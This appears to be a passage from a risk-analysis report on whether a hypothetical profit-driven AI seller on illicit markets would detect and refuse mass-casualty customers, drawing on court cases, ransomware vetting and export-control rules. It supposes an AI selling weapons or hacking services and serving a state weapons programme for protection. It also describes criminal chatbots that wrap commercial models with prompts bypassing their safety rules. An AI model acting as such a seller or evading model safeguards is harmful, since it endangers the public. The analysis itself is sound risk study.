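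### What the seller should have recognised

In January 2018 the Munich court convicted Philipp K. of negligent homicide, negligent bodily harm and weapons offences, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. It did not convict him of aiding murder, because it found that he had neither known of the planned attack nor expected one, and so lacked even the weakest form of intent that aiding requires.

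Negligence required only that the seller had breached a duty of care and could have foreseen that someone might die as a result. The court regarded the illegal sale itself as a breach and added that he had not adequately checked whether the buyer was reliable. It also found that he personally could have foreseen the killings. He had told someone that there were many "nutters" on the darknet, and he had noticed David S.'s shady and unusual manner at their first meeting. The remarks at the second meeting should have alerted him that this customer might commit such a crime.

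The court also held it against Philipp K. that he knew the weapons used in the 2015 Paris attacks had possibly come from the same forum. This finding concerns only what he had heard, and the weapons' supposed darknet origin remains unproven.

Relatives of the victims believed that Philipp K. had known much more, and wanted the court to convict him of aiding murder. The Local's *Man who sold gun to Munich mass murderer given seven years' jail* reports that prosecutors, too, claimed he knew of the plans and shared the killer's far-right views. DW's *Munich shooting* (2018) reports a weaker claim by the prosecution, that he should have known from the circumstances that people were likely to get hurt. The judge called him a right-wing radical and a racist but did not find that he knew of the plans. His racism might explain why talk of shooting foreigners did not end the deal, but it does not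 show that he knew of a plan.

*Negligent homicide by selling guns in Darknet*, from criminal-law-germany.lawyer, reports that both sides appealed and failed. The relatives again sought a conviction for aiding murder, and Philipp K. sought an acquittal. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in January 2019 without giving reasons, so its decision added nothing about what the seller knew.

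The court held that the danger was foreseeable, which gave the seller enough grounds for suspicion to refuse. The "should have recognised" standard did not require that a careful seller would have identified David S. as a mass killer, or even thought an attack probable.

In BGH (2025), the Federal Court of Justice overturned a gun-shop owner's conviction for negligent homicide. He had sold a pistol to an unlicensed sports shooter, who later shot his partner. The lower court had reasoned that anyone who gives a gun to an unlicensed person must expect it to be misused, even to kill. The federal judges rejected this as too general and sent the case back for a new trial. They required evidence that the owner knew, or should have known, specific facts that cast doubt on this customer's fitness to own a gun. The owner had known him only as a keen sportsman who had bought a gun cabinet and expected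 his licence soon.

The Munich seller had many more warning signs than the shop owner, but some of them came from seeing the buyer in person. An AI seller communicating only by message would not have seen the buyer's coat or nervousness, although the remark about shooting foreigners would have been just as alarming in writing.

### The forum's operator

A separate court in Karlsruhe convicted the man who ran the forum from 2013 to June 2017. DW's *Darknet operator sentenced to six years* (2018) reports that he received six years for negligent homicide, negligent bodily harm and abetting illegal sales of weapons and drugs. He told the court that he didn't care about the drugs and had assumed the guns were fakes. The judge replied that David S. could not have bought the weapon without the platform and that even "the simplest of minds" would recognise the dangers of such anonymous communication.

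The operator had never met the buyer and knew far less about him than Philipp K. did, but he controlled what people could trade on the forum. He had hidden its weapons category after the Paris attacks and later made it visible again, which suggests he recognised that the product was dangerous without knowing anything about a particular customer.

Germany has since made it an offence to run a criminal trading platform, so prosecutors can rely on the platform's purpose and need not show that its operator could have foreseen a particular killing. LG Bamberg's *Voraussetzungen des strafbaren Betreibens krimineller Handelsplattformen im Internet in Verbrechensförderungsabsicht* (2023) covers one such conviction, of a drug forum's operator. The offence makes it legally riskier for operators to tolerate a dangerous category of goods, but gives them no better way to vet buyers.

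### The poison seller who knew

Jesse Korff, a 19-year-old from Florida, sold ricin and abrin, two potentially lethal toxins, on a market called Black Market Reloaded. He had buyers in India, Austria, Denmark and the United Kingdom, according to *Florida man sentenced to 110 months in prison* (2015), a statement by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He advertised the toxins as a means of killing people and advised buyers on how to use them.

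In December 2013, a customer in London told a Florida seller she intended to kill her mother, and he supplied her with abrin. ICE's *Florida man admits to producing, selling deadly toxins* reports that she later claimed it had not worked, and he agreed to send more. Before he could send it, an undercover agent posing as another customer ordered two doses for $2,500. Police arrested him in January 2014, and he pleaded guilty to toxin and smuggling offences and to conspiring to kill a person abroad. A judge sentenced him to 110 months in prison.

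The London customer named only one intended victim, so she was not a mass-casualty customer. Korff's case is still relevant to such customers because it shows that a seller can know a buyer's purpose and still not refuse the order. Philipp K. could have said that he had only a vague suspicion, but Korff knew that the stated purpose was murder. He could have refused the order, but instead he agreed to a second delivery.

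Better identification might have changed the outcome in Munich if it had come before the first sale and the seller had cared enough to act on it. It would have changed nothing in Florida, because the seller already had the information. Both sellers risked years in prison, which gave them a strong selfish reason to refuse. According to UNODC, Philipp K. ignored the dangers for profit. He said he collapsed when he learned who had carried out the massacre, but he was arranging another sale within weeks.

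Two sellers cannot show how most sellers behave, and an AI seller might weigh its losses more consistently than they did. But the self-interest argument depends on the seller both recognising a dangerous order and giving the risk more weight than the immediate payment.

### How often the buyer is a police officer

Both sellers were arrested because they sold to an undercover officer. Some of a seller's customers can therefore be investigators, and they can be a noticeable share when the seller has few customers. There appears to be no published figure for this share. Korff had at least five buyers, one of whom was an agent, but the total is unknown and may include other officers.

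Undercover agents probably make up a larger share of buyers for weapons and toxins than for drugs, because investigators have more reason to look for the sellers. US agents began investigating Black Market Reloaded in April 2013, four months before Korff opened his seller's profile. ICE's *Fla. man arrested, charged in NJ with sale of deadly toxin* (2014) describes how an agent answered his listing and talked with him about killing someone. This agent and the London customer must have looked much alike to Korff.

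The risk of a sting gives a seller a reason to refuse toxin orders even if it can't tell which buyers are killers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 toxin orders comes from an officer and that each order brings in $2,500. Refusing them all makes financial sense if a sting would cost the seller more than $125,000. An AI seller can't go to prison, but investigators might seize its money or shut down its servers, and it would have to estimate what that would cost.

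A rule against customers who talk of killing would not catch every undercover officer, however. German customs investigators arrested a darknet user who let them take over the user's account. They used it to order a rifle and a pistol from Philipp K. for €8,000, and arrested him at the Marburg bus station in August 2016. They did not need to say they planned to kill anyone, and the account had belonged to a real darknet user. A seller cannot tell from an account's history who is using it now.

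### The cases nobody hears about

Known cases are a poor sample of what sellers notice, because they become public when the police catch someone. Zöller (2019), in *Strafbarkeit und Strafverfolgung des Betreibens internetbasierter Handelsplattformen für illegale Waren und Dienstleistungen*, presents the Munich sale as the first of three examples of successful investigations. There are also no exact figures for criminal forums, according to the Deutscher Bundestag bill, since new ones keep appearing and conceal what they do.

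Undercover purchases make this bias worse. An officer can arrest only a seller who agrees to sell, so the method mostly catches sellers who are careless or indifferent about their customers. A dealer who refused every buyer talking of shooting people would be less likely to appear in a court record. The two cases therefore show that sellers can miss or ignore warning signs, but not how often they do.

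These cases also cannot provide a base rate for buyers who plan a massacre. Philipp K. had bought more than ten firearms for his business, and one of his customers became a mass killer. His trade received this attention only after the massacre, so his case doesn't show that one in every ten or so darknet gun buyers plans one.

The account of what Philipp K. knew is also open to doubt, because David S. died before the trial. Unless someone overheard their conversations, Philipp K. was the only surviving witness to them, and he had good reason to play down what he understood. But he cooperated with the court, and the record contains remarks that helped to convict him. An AI seller's complete message log would leave less doubt about what the buyer wrote, though it would not show what the buyer meant.

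The largest gap in the evidence is about refusals. David S.'s earlier attempts to buy a pistol had failed, and some of those sellers may have refused because he alarmed them. Others may have been swindlers with no gun to sell, or may have wanted more than he could pay.

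## Customer checks in cybercrime services, and who buys there

Sellers of cybercrime services often ask more of their customers than the pistol and poison dealers of the previous section, who worked alone and asked very little. Some require a deposit, a reference or evidence of past break-ins before accepting a customer, and some forbid their customers to attack hospitals. They also deliver everything through messages and files, so their trade is close to what an AI seller of hacking services would do.

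Ransomware groups write software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Most let outside criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks in return for a share of the ransom. Access brokers sell a way into a company's network. Attack-for-hire sites carry out DDoS attacks, which flood a target's website with traffic until it stops responding. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and ignore complaints about what their customers do with them.

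### What sellers ask of a new customer

Ransomware groups have the most reason to vet, because they give an outsider working software and earn money only if the outsider's attacks succeed. *Unintended Consequences of Ransomware* (Green, 2022) describes groups that charge an entry fee, test applicants' skills, accept only certain nationalities, or ask for proof of earlier work or a steady supply of networks to attack.

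Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a threat-intelligence report on Russian cybercriminals from May 2024 to September 2025, describes further conditions. New affiliates may have to leave a deposit, for example $5,000, on a well-known criminal forum. Groups typically expel anyone who has been inactive for a month, though PlayBoy allows only fourteen days and Mamona ten. References matter less than they did. A member of the ransomware group CHAOS complained in August 2025 that forum members once needed a perfect reputation and others to vouch for them, but that reputation now depended only on a deposit.

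The table lists the main checks. The last column is an inference, since no group has published results for customers of this kind.

| Check | Whom it is meant to catch | Effect on a mass-casualty customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference from a known criminal | Swindlers and police | Depends on the customer's contacts in the trade |
| Deposit | Swindlers, and infiltrators with little money | Small if the customer is well funded |
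| Russian language | Western police and researchers | Depends on nationality, not purpose |
| Proof of skill or past break-ins | Beginners | Probably excludes more terrorist groups than state teams |
| Regular activity | Idle accounts, including infiltrators' | May exclude someone who wants to carry out a single attack |

Access brokers examine what they sell more closely than who buys it. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, says that brokers test whether a stolen login works, try to identify the company it belongs to and estimate how much that company is worth. Some then sell to ransomware groups that have specified what they want, while others advertise to anyone.

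A broker may therefore know that a target is sensitive before knowing anything about the buyer. Green mentions a broker who offered access to the systems of an airport management company and sold it within four days. The average price of such access fell from $7,100 in 2020 to $1,923 in early 2021, so spending much time investigating each buyer would soon use up a broker's profit.

There is little public evidence on whether attack-for-hire sites question their customers. Some attack tools reach users without any check. UNICRI and UNOCT found that developers often promote DDoS tools in public Telegram channels and encourage followers and volunteers to carry out more attacks.

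CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), an advisory by cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from six countries, defines bulletproof hosts as providers that knowingly market and lease their infrastructure to cybercriminals. These hosts already expect their customers to be breaking the law and have little commercial reason to find out what crimes they are committing.

### Police, swindlers and beginners

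People often claim that these checks mainly screen for police, fraudsters and incompetent customers, and Recorded Future's evidence supports this. Its analysts think ransomware groups probably introduced their restrictions because of frequent scams and too many unqualified affiliates. Groups prefer Russian speakers because they suspect that English speakers are researchers or Western police, and the activity rule helps them remove infiltrators who join and then do nothing. The checks protect the group's income or its members' freedom, and none of them screens for customers who want to kill people.

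This explanation is partly the analysts' interpretation of forum posts and leaked messages, and the groups may have other reasons they do not discuss. But if they were worried about mass-casualty customers, they would probably ask applicants at least something about their purpose, and the conditions described by Recorded Future and Green include no such questions.

The checks may not work well against the investigators they are meant to catch. An investigator who could pay Jesse Korff $2,500 for poison could probably find $5,000 for a deposit. Deposits also don't protect affiliates from the groups. In July 2025, an affiliate of the Qilin group complained on a forum that Qilin had not paid his team its share of the ransoms and had cost it about $48,000. The forum's administrators closed the dispute without penalising Qilin.

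A check could still keep out mass-casualty customers by accident. In the earlier example of 100,000 orders, suppose a rule that buyers must speak Russian turns away four of the five mass-casualty customers and 40% of the other buyers. The share of mass-casualty customers among accepted buyers then falls from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 60,000, although the seller has not identified any of them.

If the seller makes a $1,000 profit on each ordinary order and loses an average of $10 million from each mass-casualty customer, using this crude filter avoids $40 million in losses but gives up about $40 million in profit. The seller would do much better with the check from the earlier example, which turned away only 1% of ordinary buyers. A language rule would also not stop a mass-casualty customer who speaks the right language.

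The commission system could help a seller more than the entry checks do. Many ransomware groups give affiliates a web portal for customising the software and negotiating with victims, and a site for publishing stolen data. The group can therefore see whether a customer is trying to get paid. A customer who broke into one network after another without ever demanding money would stand out, but would not if they had bought the software for a flat fee.

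Qilin noticed something similar. While defending the group in the forum dispute, its representative complained of a "weird" affiliate who had attacked twenty organisations and refused to publish them on Qilin's site. The affiliate was more likely negotiating in private to avoid sharing the ransom than acting on a political or murderous motive. The refusal also came only after the attacks. An AI seller working on commission would learn something about its customers' motives, but perhaps too late to prevent harm.

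### Rules about victims

Many ransomware groups have rules about harm that limit whom a customer may attack. Recorded Future says Anubis and PlayBoy forbid attacks on non-profit organisations, healthcare and government bodies. Groups also forbid attacks on Russia and other former Soviet states, and more recently on countries such as China, India and Brazil. Recorded Future interprets the rules as a way to protect a group's reputation and avoid trouble with the Russian authorities.

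The best-known test of such a rule began on 7 May 2021, when an affiliate of the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the systems that run the pipeline to stop the infection from spreading, and the pipeline was down for about five days. Petrol, diesel and jet fuel ran short in some areas, and drivers began panic-buying. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom.

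On 10 May, DarkSide blamed the affiliate and said it would introduce an approval process for all future attacks, according to Green. The US government reportedly seized some of its cryptocurrency, and on 14 May the group announced that it was closing, so it never had to show that it could run such a process. Green also reports a suspicion that the closure was an exit scam, with the operators using the crisis as an excuse to keep money they owed to affiliates.

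DarkSide's promise gives some support to the self-interest argument, because a criminal business offered to check its customers' plans after an attack drew more attention than it wanted. But it made the offer after the damage, and it offered to check targets. The affiliate had attacked the pipeline for money, like an ordinary criminal buyer, so even a perfect test for mass-casualty customers would not have flagged him.

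Three large criminal forums then banned ransomware advertisements. *Cancel Culture Reaches the Criminal Underground* (2021), by the security company Flare, compares this with earlier bans on goods such as weapons and poisons, which forum operators thought would attract too much attention for too little revenue. The ransomware ban was more surprising because ransomware was very profitable. It was also narrow, since the same forums still carried advertisements from access brokers, who supply ransomware groups. Recorded Future counted at least 21 new ransomware programmes openly looking for affiliates after May 2024.

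According to the NCSC and NCA, some ransomware groups enforce their rules by vetting the victim before they supply the ransomware, while others act afterwards by refusing to supply the affiliate again. The group often gets involved only after the affiliate has broken into the network. When a LockBit affiliate attacked Britain's Royal Mail, LockBit denied responsibility until it had worked out which affiliate was behind the attack.

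Green describes how members of a criminal forum turned on the group SunCrypt after an attack on a New Jersey hospital, which broke a rule against attacking hospitals. SunCrypt's representatives replied that an affiliate had carried out the attack and had been punished, and added, "we don't do hospitals, government agencies, airports, and so on." The group then took down its site for stolen data and published nothing there for several months. The rule did not prevent the attack, but breaking it damaged SunCrypt's reputation.

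Even a group that enforces its rules before an attack may misjudge the consequences. The NCSC and NCA say modern supply chains are so complex that criminals cannot know whether an attack will affect healthcare or other critical services. A company with no obvious link to healthcare may supply a hospital. An AI seller could read more about a target than a ransomware gang would, but some supply relationships appear only in private contracts.

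Attacks on hospitals also show why a dangerous target is weak evidence that a buyer wants to cause mass casualties. Hospitals are under great pressure to pay, and they store private records that criminals can threaten to publish. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service blocked access to appointment data, and some surgeons went looking for patients who had already had their operations. Many ordinary criminals would accept this risk to patients for a ransom. An AI seller that refused every order to attack a hospital would prevent some harm, but most of the buyers it refused would probably be extortionists.

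Groups enforce one rule more reliably by building it into the software. Green reports that many types of ransomware will not run on a computer whose default keyboard setting is Cyrillic, which protects users in Russia and neighbouring countries. The check happens before any damage occurs, so nobody has to trust the affiliate to follow the rule. An AI seller could do the same for some kinds of harm, but only where its product can detect the forbidden target. A program can easily read a keyboard setting, but a hospital's computers may look much like those of any other office.

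Some published rules may be little more than advertising. In January 2025, a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 promised not to attack hospitals or schools, though the promise did not cover private dental and plastic-surgery clinics or major universities. According to figures quoted by Recorded Future, other groups had already listed at least 56 of the first 64 victims on Babuk 2.0's site. Recorded Future considers the group an impostor. It could publish strict rules without giving anything up because it was mostly relisting other groups' victims.

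### The CyberBunker trial

CyberBunker was a bulletproof host that operated from a former NATO bunker in western Germany. In 2013 it publicly offered to host anything except child pornography and terrorism-related material. An AI seller might publish a similar policy that accepts ordinary crime but excludes the worst.

At least half of CyberBunker's policy failed. DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021) reports that the servers enabled trade in images of child abuse, as well as in drugs and contract killings. Either the staff did not enforce the policy or they did not know what customers kept on the servers.

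Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center* describes how police tried to prove that CyberBunker actively helped customers it knew to be criminals. Investigators bought thousands of dollars' worth of bitcoin, built a website that looked like a fraudulent lottery and tried to have the company host it. They later raided the bunker and seized 403 servers.

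In December 2021, a court in Trier convicted eight people of forming and belonging to a criminal organisation, and sentenced the main defendant to more than five years in prison. But it acquitted all eight of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes committed through the websites they hosted, according to Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021).

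The two results depend on different kinds of knowledge. *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (Safferling, 2023) summarises the court's finding that the defendants rented out their data centre to operators of illegal trading platforms in particular. Prosecutors could show this from how the business as a whole worked. German law requires an accomplice to have the "double intent" of the title, which means intending both to help and for the other person to commit the offence. The accomplice must also have a sufficiently definite idea of that offence, which is much harder to prove for a host with many customers.

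On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice also considered Germany's liability exemption for hosting companies, which depends on whether a company knew about the illegal activity or content (BGH 2023). The exemption therefore gives a host some reason not to check what its customers are doing. But the acquittals do not show that the defendants were unaware, because a criminal court needs proof and some of the data on the servers was encrypted.

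Investigators who had CyberBunker's servers could not identify most of its customers either. About two years after the raid, prosecutors had opened 227 further cases against customers but had to drop most of them because they had no leads on who the customers were. This suggests that a host that wanted to know its customers' names would often have failed to learn them.

The CyberBunker evidence applies most directly to an AI seller that rents out servers or other general-purpose tools. A seller that does the work itself, such as breaking into a named company, has to know what the job is, so it would have difficulty claiming that it never looked at what the customer wanted.

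### What criminal chatbots forbid

Criminals have begun selling AI services to one another. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), sellers offer chatbots by subscription and promise uncensored answers, privacy and reduced logging. These services don't count as AI sellers here because people run them, but a program already handles the customer's request.

Rapid7 does not report a list of forbidden uses for any of these chatbots, which their sellers advertise as unrestricted. A seller that blocked questions about mass killing would have to admit that its chatbot was censored, and customers might suspect that somebody was reading their messages. Sellers that reduce logging also keep less of the information they would need to notice a dangerous customer over several conversations.

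One such service, the dark web chatbot DIG AI, has no customer accounts, and anyone can open it in the Tor browser without registering. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports that the security company Resecurity tested the chatbot with terms related to explosives, drugs and fraud, and judged the answers good enough for malicious use in practice. Resecurity sells protection against such threats, so it has an interest in presenting them as serious. But its tests give no sign that the operator, who uses the alias Pitch, checks who is asking or why.

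Other companies may apply checks without the seller's help. Rapid7 found that many of these chatbots are simple interfaces to commercial models, with instructions meant to bypass the models' safety rules. Pitch claims that DIG AI runs on a version of ChatGPT. The company behind the model might refuse a request or close the chatbot operator's account, but it would see the operator as its customer and could not tell which of the operator's users had made the request.

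Fraud is also common in this market. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived relabellings of public models, and some as outright scams. The self-interest argument applies only to sellers who expect to stay in business, because a seller who plans to disappear with the subscription money has no reason to worry about what a customer might do a year later.

### Terrorists among the buyers

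UNICRI and UNOCT's 2024 study is the most direct attempt to find out whether terrorists buy cybercrime services. The researchers collected material from the dark web and encrypted channels, consulted threat-intelligence companies, non-governmental organisations and police forces, and sent a survey to counter-terrorism and law-enforcement agencies. They called the study exploratory and its findings indicative.

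The researchers could not link enough attacks to terrorists, so they widened the study to cover anyone who uses cyber-attacks to advance political, religious or social beliefs. They then inferred from those findings what might also be true of terrorists.

| Service | What UNICRI and UNOCT found about belief-driven attackers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS attacks | They use, build and share attack tools | Well documented |
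| Stolen data | They steal data, then sell it or give it away | Several cases |
| Network access | They seem able to break into networks | Too little to tell whether they buy access |
| Ransomware | A few have become involved, including as sellers | Limited |
| Packages of several services | A criminal group announced one on Telegram | Limited |
| Services that hide cryptocurrency payments | Terrorist groups have used many of them | Unclear how often, or whether for cyber-attacks |

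The evidence is strongest for DDoS attacks, which mostly disrupt websites, and much weaker for services that could do more damage. This may reflect what these buyers want or can manage. It may also be because website outages are public, so researchers can see them more easily than private sales of logins.

The researchers argue that terrorists probably buy cybercrime services, even where no purchase has come to light. Terrorist groups have called for cyber-attacks and have used dark-web markets, where these services are sold, for other purposes. This is a reasonable argument that such purchases could happen, but it doesn't show how often they do.

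The study also found that terrorist groups' own cyber-attacks had gone little beyond simple hacks, defacing websites and publishing personal details. In 2015 an outside hacker, Ardit Ferizi, broke into servers in the United States and took the personal details of about 1,300 military and government staff. He contacted members of Islamic State through Twitter and Skype and gave them the data, which the group's hacking division published. No customer check would have stopped him, because he chose the recipient himself.

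Some suppliers also have a cause, so profit and belief can mix on both sides of a sale. GhostSec, a self-described vigilante hacker group, began selling ransomware called GhostLocker for $999, with a later price of $4,999, and other groups said they intended to use it.

UNICRI and UNOCT conclude that profit-driven and belief-driven actors are "often indistinguishable", and that a person's motives can change with time and circumstances. An attack that looks financially motivated may have targeted its victim for political reasons. If this is right, a seller could correctly judge a customer to be an ordinary criminal at the first order, but the customer's motives could have changed by the fifth.

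An AI seller would see some private messages that the researchers could not, so it might recognise belief-driven buyers more often than they did. But that would not be enough to identify a mass-casualty customer, because most of the belief-driven attackers in the study wanted to take down websites or embarrass their opponents. If a seller refused every belief-driven buyer, nearly all of the people it refused would not be mass-casualty customers.

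### States as customers

Some criminals have knowingly worked for a state. Recorded Future analysed leaked messages from Conti, a Russian ransomware group, in which a senior member called "Professor" discussed his contacts with Russian intelligence. He knew that the foreign intelligence service wanted information related to COVID-19, and he provided a list for military intelligence to review. Conti also supposedly targeted members of Bellingcat, a group of investigative researchers, for the FSB, a Russian security service.

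According to Recorded Future, the evidence that intelligence officials gave Conti tasks is anecdotal. The relationship was also not a normal sale. Professor may have been an informant or may have been paying bribes to avoid arrest. In either case, he already knew his contacts, so he did not have to work out from an anonymous order that he was dealing with a state.

In other cases, outsiders cannot tell whether a state was involved. Conti broke into Academi, an American private military contractor, in July 2020, and the Russian government seems to have received files taken from the company. Officials may have asked for the attack, or the hackers may have acted out of patriotism. Green reports similar doubts about WastedLocker and Hades, two kinds of ransomware linked to the Russian group Evil Corp. Both may have been cover for espionage. WastedLocker had no site for publishing stolen data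 when every other major operation had one, and victims of an early Hades attack had trouble reaching anyone to negotiate a ransom.

A customer's lack of interest in ransom payments can therefore indicate a state, and could also indicate a mass-casualty customer. The NCSC and NCA mention two much larger attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, that posed as ransomware although victims could not recover their data by paying. But a seller that had charged a flat fee for the software would not have seen this until the attack was under way.

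Suppliers further from the attack may know nothing about it. According to CISA's advisory, bulletproof hosts increasingly rent servers from legitimate companies and lease them to cybercriminals, so those companies may help the criminals unknowingly. The agencies have seen a marked increase in attacks from such servers on critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. Even if an attacker worked for a state, the company that owned the server would see only the reseller.

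Known cases probably exaggerate how often sellers recognise that a customer is a state. The evidence on Conti comes largely from its members' own messages. If a state bought a tool under an alias and the sellers took it for an ordinary criminal, such messages would not show that the buyer was a state. The number of these purchases is unknown.

The extent of the known relationships is also disputed. Britain's National Crime Agency judged in 2023 that the state was highly likely only tolerating most of the leading Russian-language groups linked to it. Recorded Future believes that Russia has since moved from passive tolerance to active management, protecting groups that are useful to it and sacrificing others. Both accounts concern Russia, and relations between criminals and officials may differ elsewhere.

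None of this shows that a state weapons programme has bought from cybercriminals. The Russian officials in the Conti messages wanted information. A seller that recognised them as a state customer would still not know whether they wanted a vaccine formula, a journalist's emails or part of a weapon.

A seller who recognised that a customer was a state might also be more willing to accept the order. Recorded Future thinks it most likely that Russian cybercriminals pay the security services for protection, and that those who provide too little support risk harassment. Russian authorities announced nearly 100 arrests in the case of Cryptex and UAPS, two money-laundering services that seem to have offered the state little intelligence. By contrast, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four members of Conti and the related group Trickbot who were on the European Union's most-wanted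 list.

The seller's rule from the first section can include this benefit. If B is the value of the state's protection, the seller should refuse only when

p × L > F + B.

An AI seller would need servers and payment channels that nobody shut down, and a friendly government could offer both. If this benefit were large enough, a seller that correctly identified a customer as a state weapons programme would have a selfish reason to serve it.

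## What suppliers who check identity catch and miss

Suppliers of chemicals, laboratory equipment and radioactive materials usually know a customer's name, delivery address and stated purpose, and can check them. The criminal sellers described in the previous two sections could check very little, and an anonymous AI seller would be in much the same position. Lawful suppliers' record of catching dangerous customers is therefore a rough guide to what an AI seller would lose by trading anonymously.

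### The Aldawsari order

In late January 2011, Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, ordered phenol from Carolina Biological Supply. College chemistry classes routinely use phenol, but it can also be an ingredient in an explosive. He paid $434.57 with his own debit card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011).

ASIS International's *Tripping Up Terrorists* (2012) explains that the company normally accepted such orders only for delivery to businesses, but Aldawsari wanted to collect his from a shipping service. The company's president told the Los Angeles Times that the company recognised the order as suspicious one day after sending it. It notified the FBI and had the parcel returned.

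Staff at the freight company's Lubbock terminal also became suspicious when Aldawsari phoned about an incoming package and asked them to hold it for him, according to FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect*. The company told him the order had gone back to the supplier, and it called the police.

At an FBI agent's request, an employee of the supplier then phoned Aldawsari, who said he wanted the phenol for "off-campus, personal research". The agent phoned next, posing as another employee, and Aldawsari said he was trying to reduce the smell of cleaning products. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) adds that he falsely claimed a connection with a university. Frustrated by the questions, he cancelled the order and placed one with another company.

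The table lists what looked wrong. The last column is an inference about an anonymous sale.

| What looked wrong | Who learned of it | In an anonymous sale |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to a shipping service | Supplier | Absent for files and messages, and normal for physical goods |
| A request to hold the parcel | Freight company | A carrier might notice, but the seller would not |
| Research outside any campus | Supplier and FBI | Visible, but the buyer could give any purpose or none |
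| A false university connection | FBI | Absent, because buyers rarely name an institution |
| Annoyance at being questioned | Supplier and FBI | Visible, but common among buyers who value privacy |

Carolina Biological Supply could recognise an unusual delivery because it knew what its usual deliveries looked like. An AI seller in an anonymous market could also compare new orders with its usual ones, but its customers would routinely hide their addresses, so the sign that first alarmed the supplier would mean little there.

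The supplier noticed that Aldawsari's order didn't fit its normal trade, but it did not identify him as a terrorist. The FBI discovered the end use by searching his apartment and reading his emails and journal, which contained years of planning and a list of possible targets that included dams and the homes of former soldiers. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison. A federal appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence, according to Justia's *United States v. Aldawsari* (2014).

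An AI seller could become as suspicious of a customer as Carolina Biological Supply did, without being able to search anyone's home. It would also need to act sooner. The company became suspicious after the goods had shipped and could still get them back, but an AI seller cannot recall a file or a stolen password once the buyer has copied it.

This success was incomplete, because Aldawsari had already bought two other ingredients in December 2010, apparently without alarming anyone. The prosecutor said Aldawsari might have gone undetected without the observations of private citizens. He was also easy to trace because he acted alone and paid with a card in his own name.

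### How much an exporter must know

Companies that export sensitive goods routinely make similar judgements, and US law defines how much they must know before they are at fault. The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* requires a licence for any item covered by the export regulations, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knows the buyer will put it to a restricted nuclear use. The rule exempts some destinations.

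The rule once applied to exporters who "know or have reason to know" of such a use. The rule now uses only "know", but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, explains in *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* that exporters' responsibilities are unchanged. The agency's definition of knowledge, which the law firm MassPoint quotes, includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them.

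BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists steps for applying the standard. The exporter first looks for red flags, abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper end use, recipient or destination. If it finds none, it may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. If it finds any, it must ask about the end use and the final recipient and reconsider everything it has learned. An exporter that still has concerns should drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait.

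An AI seller following its own interests would need a stricter standard than "high probability". That term has no fixed number, but in the earlier example with a $10 million loss, the seller was better off refusing once the chance of a mass-casualty customer exceeded 0.01%. An exporter could lawfully accept many orders above that level if there was no red flag and no other rule required a licence.

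BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing the end use. A company might be tempted to do this because its liability depends on what it knew. The AI seller in the self-interest argument would have less reason to avoid learning what a buyer planned, because ignorance would help it only if somebody later judged its conduct. If an attack destroyed the power supply or payment system it relied on, it would suffer the same loss whether or not it had known.

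BIS lists 29 red flags, and the first 12 apply to goods of many kinds. Most would be useless on an anonymous market:

- Four would fit almost every buyer, namely reluctance to discuss the end use, evasive answers about where the product will go, little business background, and paying in full where a normal customer would use credit.
- Five depend on knowing the buyer's business or country, or on a physical shipment.
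- One concerns vague delivery dates and remote destinations, and only the dates would matter for a digital service.
- Two would survive largely intact. One is a buyer who wants a product without understanding what it does, and the other is a buyer who declines the usual installation, training or maintenance.

The last two would still produce many false alarms, because beginners at fraud often buy tools they don't understand and experienced hackers may not want training.

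Exporters can also demand an end-user certificate, which names the final buyer. The Washington Times (2009) reported that many products with both civilian and military uses would require a licence and such a certificate for buyers abroad but not for buyers in the United States.

A certificate is better evidence than the stated purposes discussed in the section on cheap talk, because US rules prohibit false statements in export documents. An established company that signs a false one risks its business. But a company created for a single purchase has much less to lose, so its certificate may be little better evidence than a message on a dark-web forum.

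### When the buyer is not the user

Checking the immediate buyer can reveal the end user only if the buyer keeps the goods or admits where they are going. If the buyer is an intermediary, a supplier can confirm a real name, address and business and still know nothing about the client.

BIS's red flags include an order that lists a freight forwarder as the final destination, which resembles what alarmed Aldawsari's supplier. Another is an order for customised chip-making equipment from a distributor with no factory, since the distributor could not be the end user. This second sign is not useful for ordinary goods, because distributors routinely buy those for resale.

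A small calculation shows what intermediaries do to a good check. Suppose, as before, that a check flags 90% of mass-casualty customers who order directly and 1% of everyone else. If 60% of mass-casualty customers order through intermediaries who look like any other buyer, the overall catch rate becomes

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 1% = 36.6%.

The identity check works as it did before, but for most of these orders it now examines the intermediary instead of the end customer. Among orders that come through intermediaries, its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning the result gives no evidence about whether the end customer intends mass casualties.

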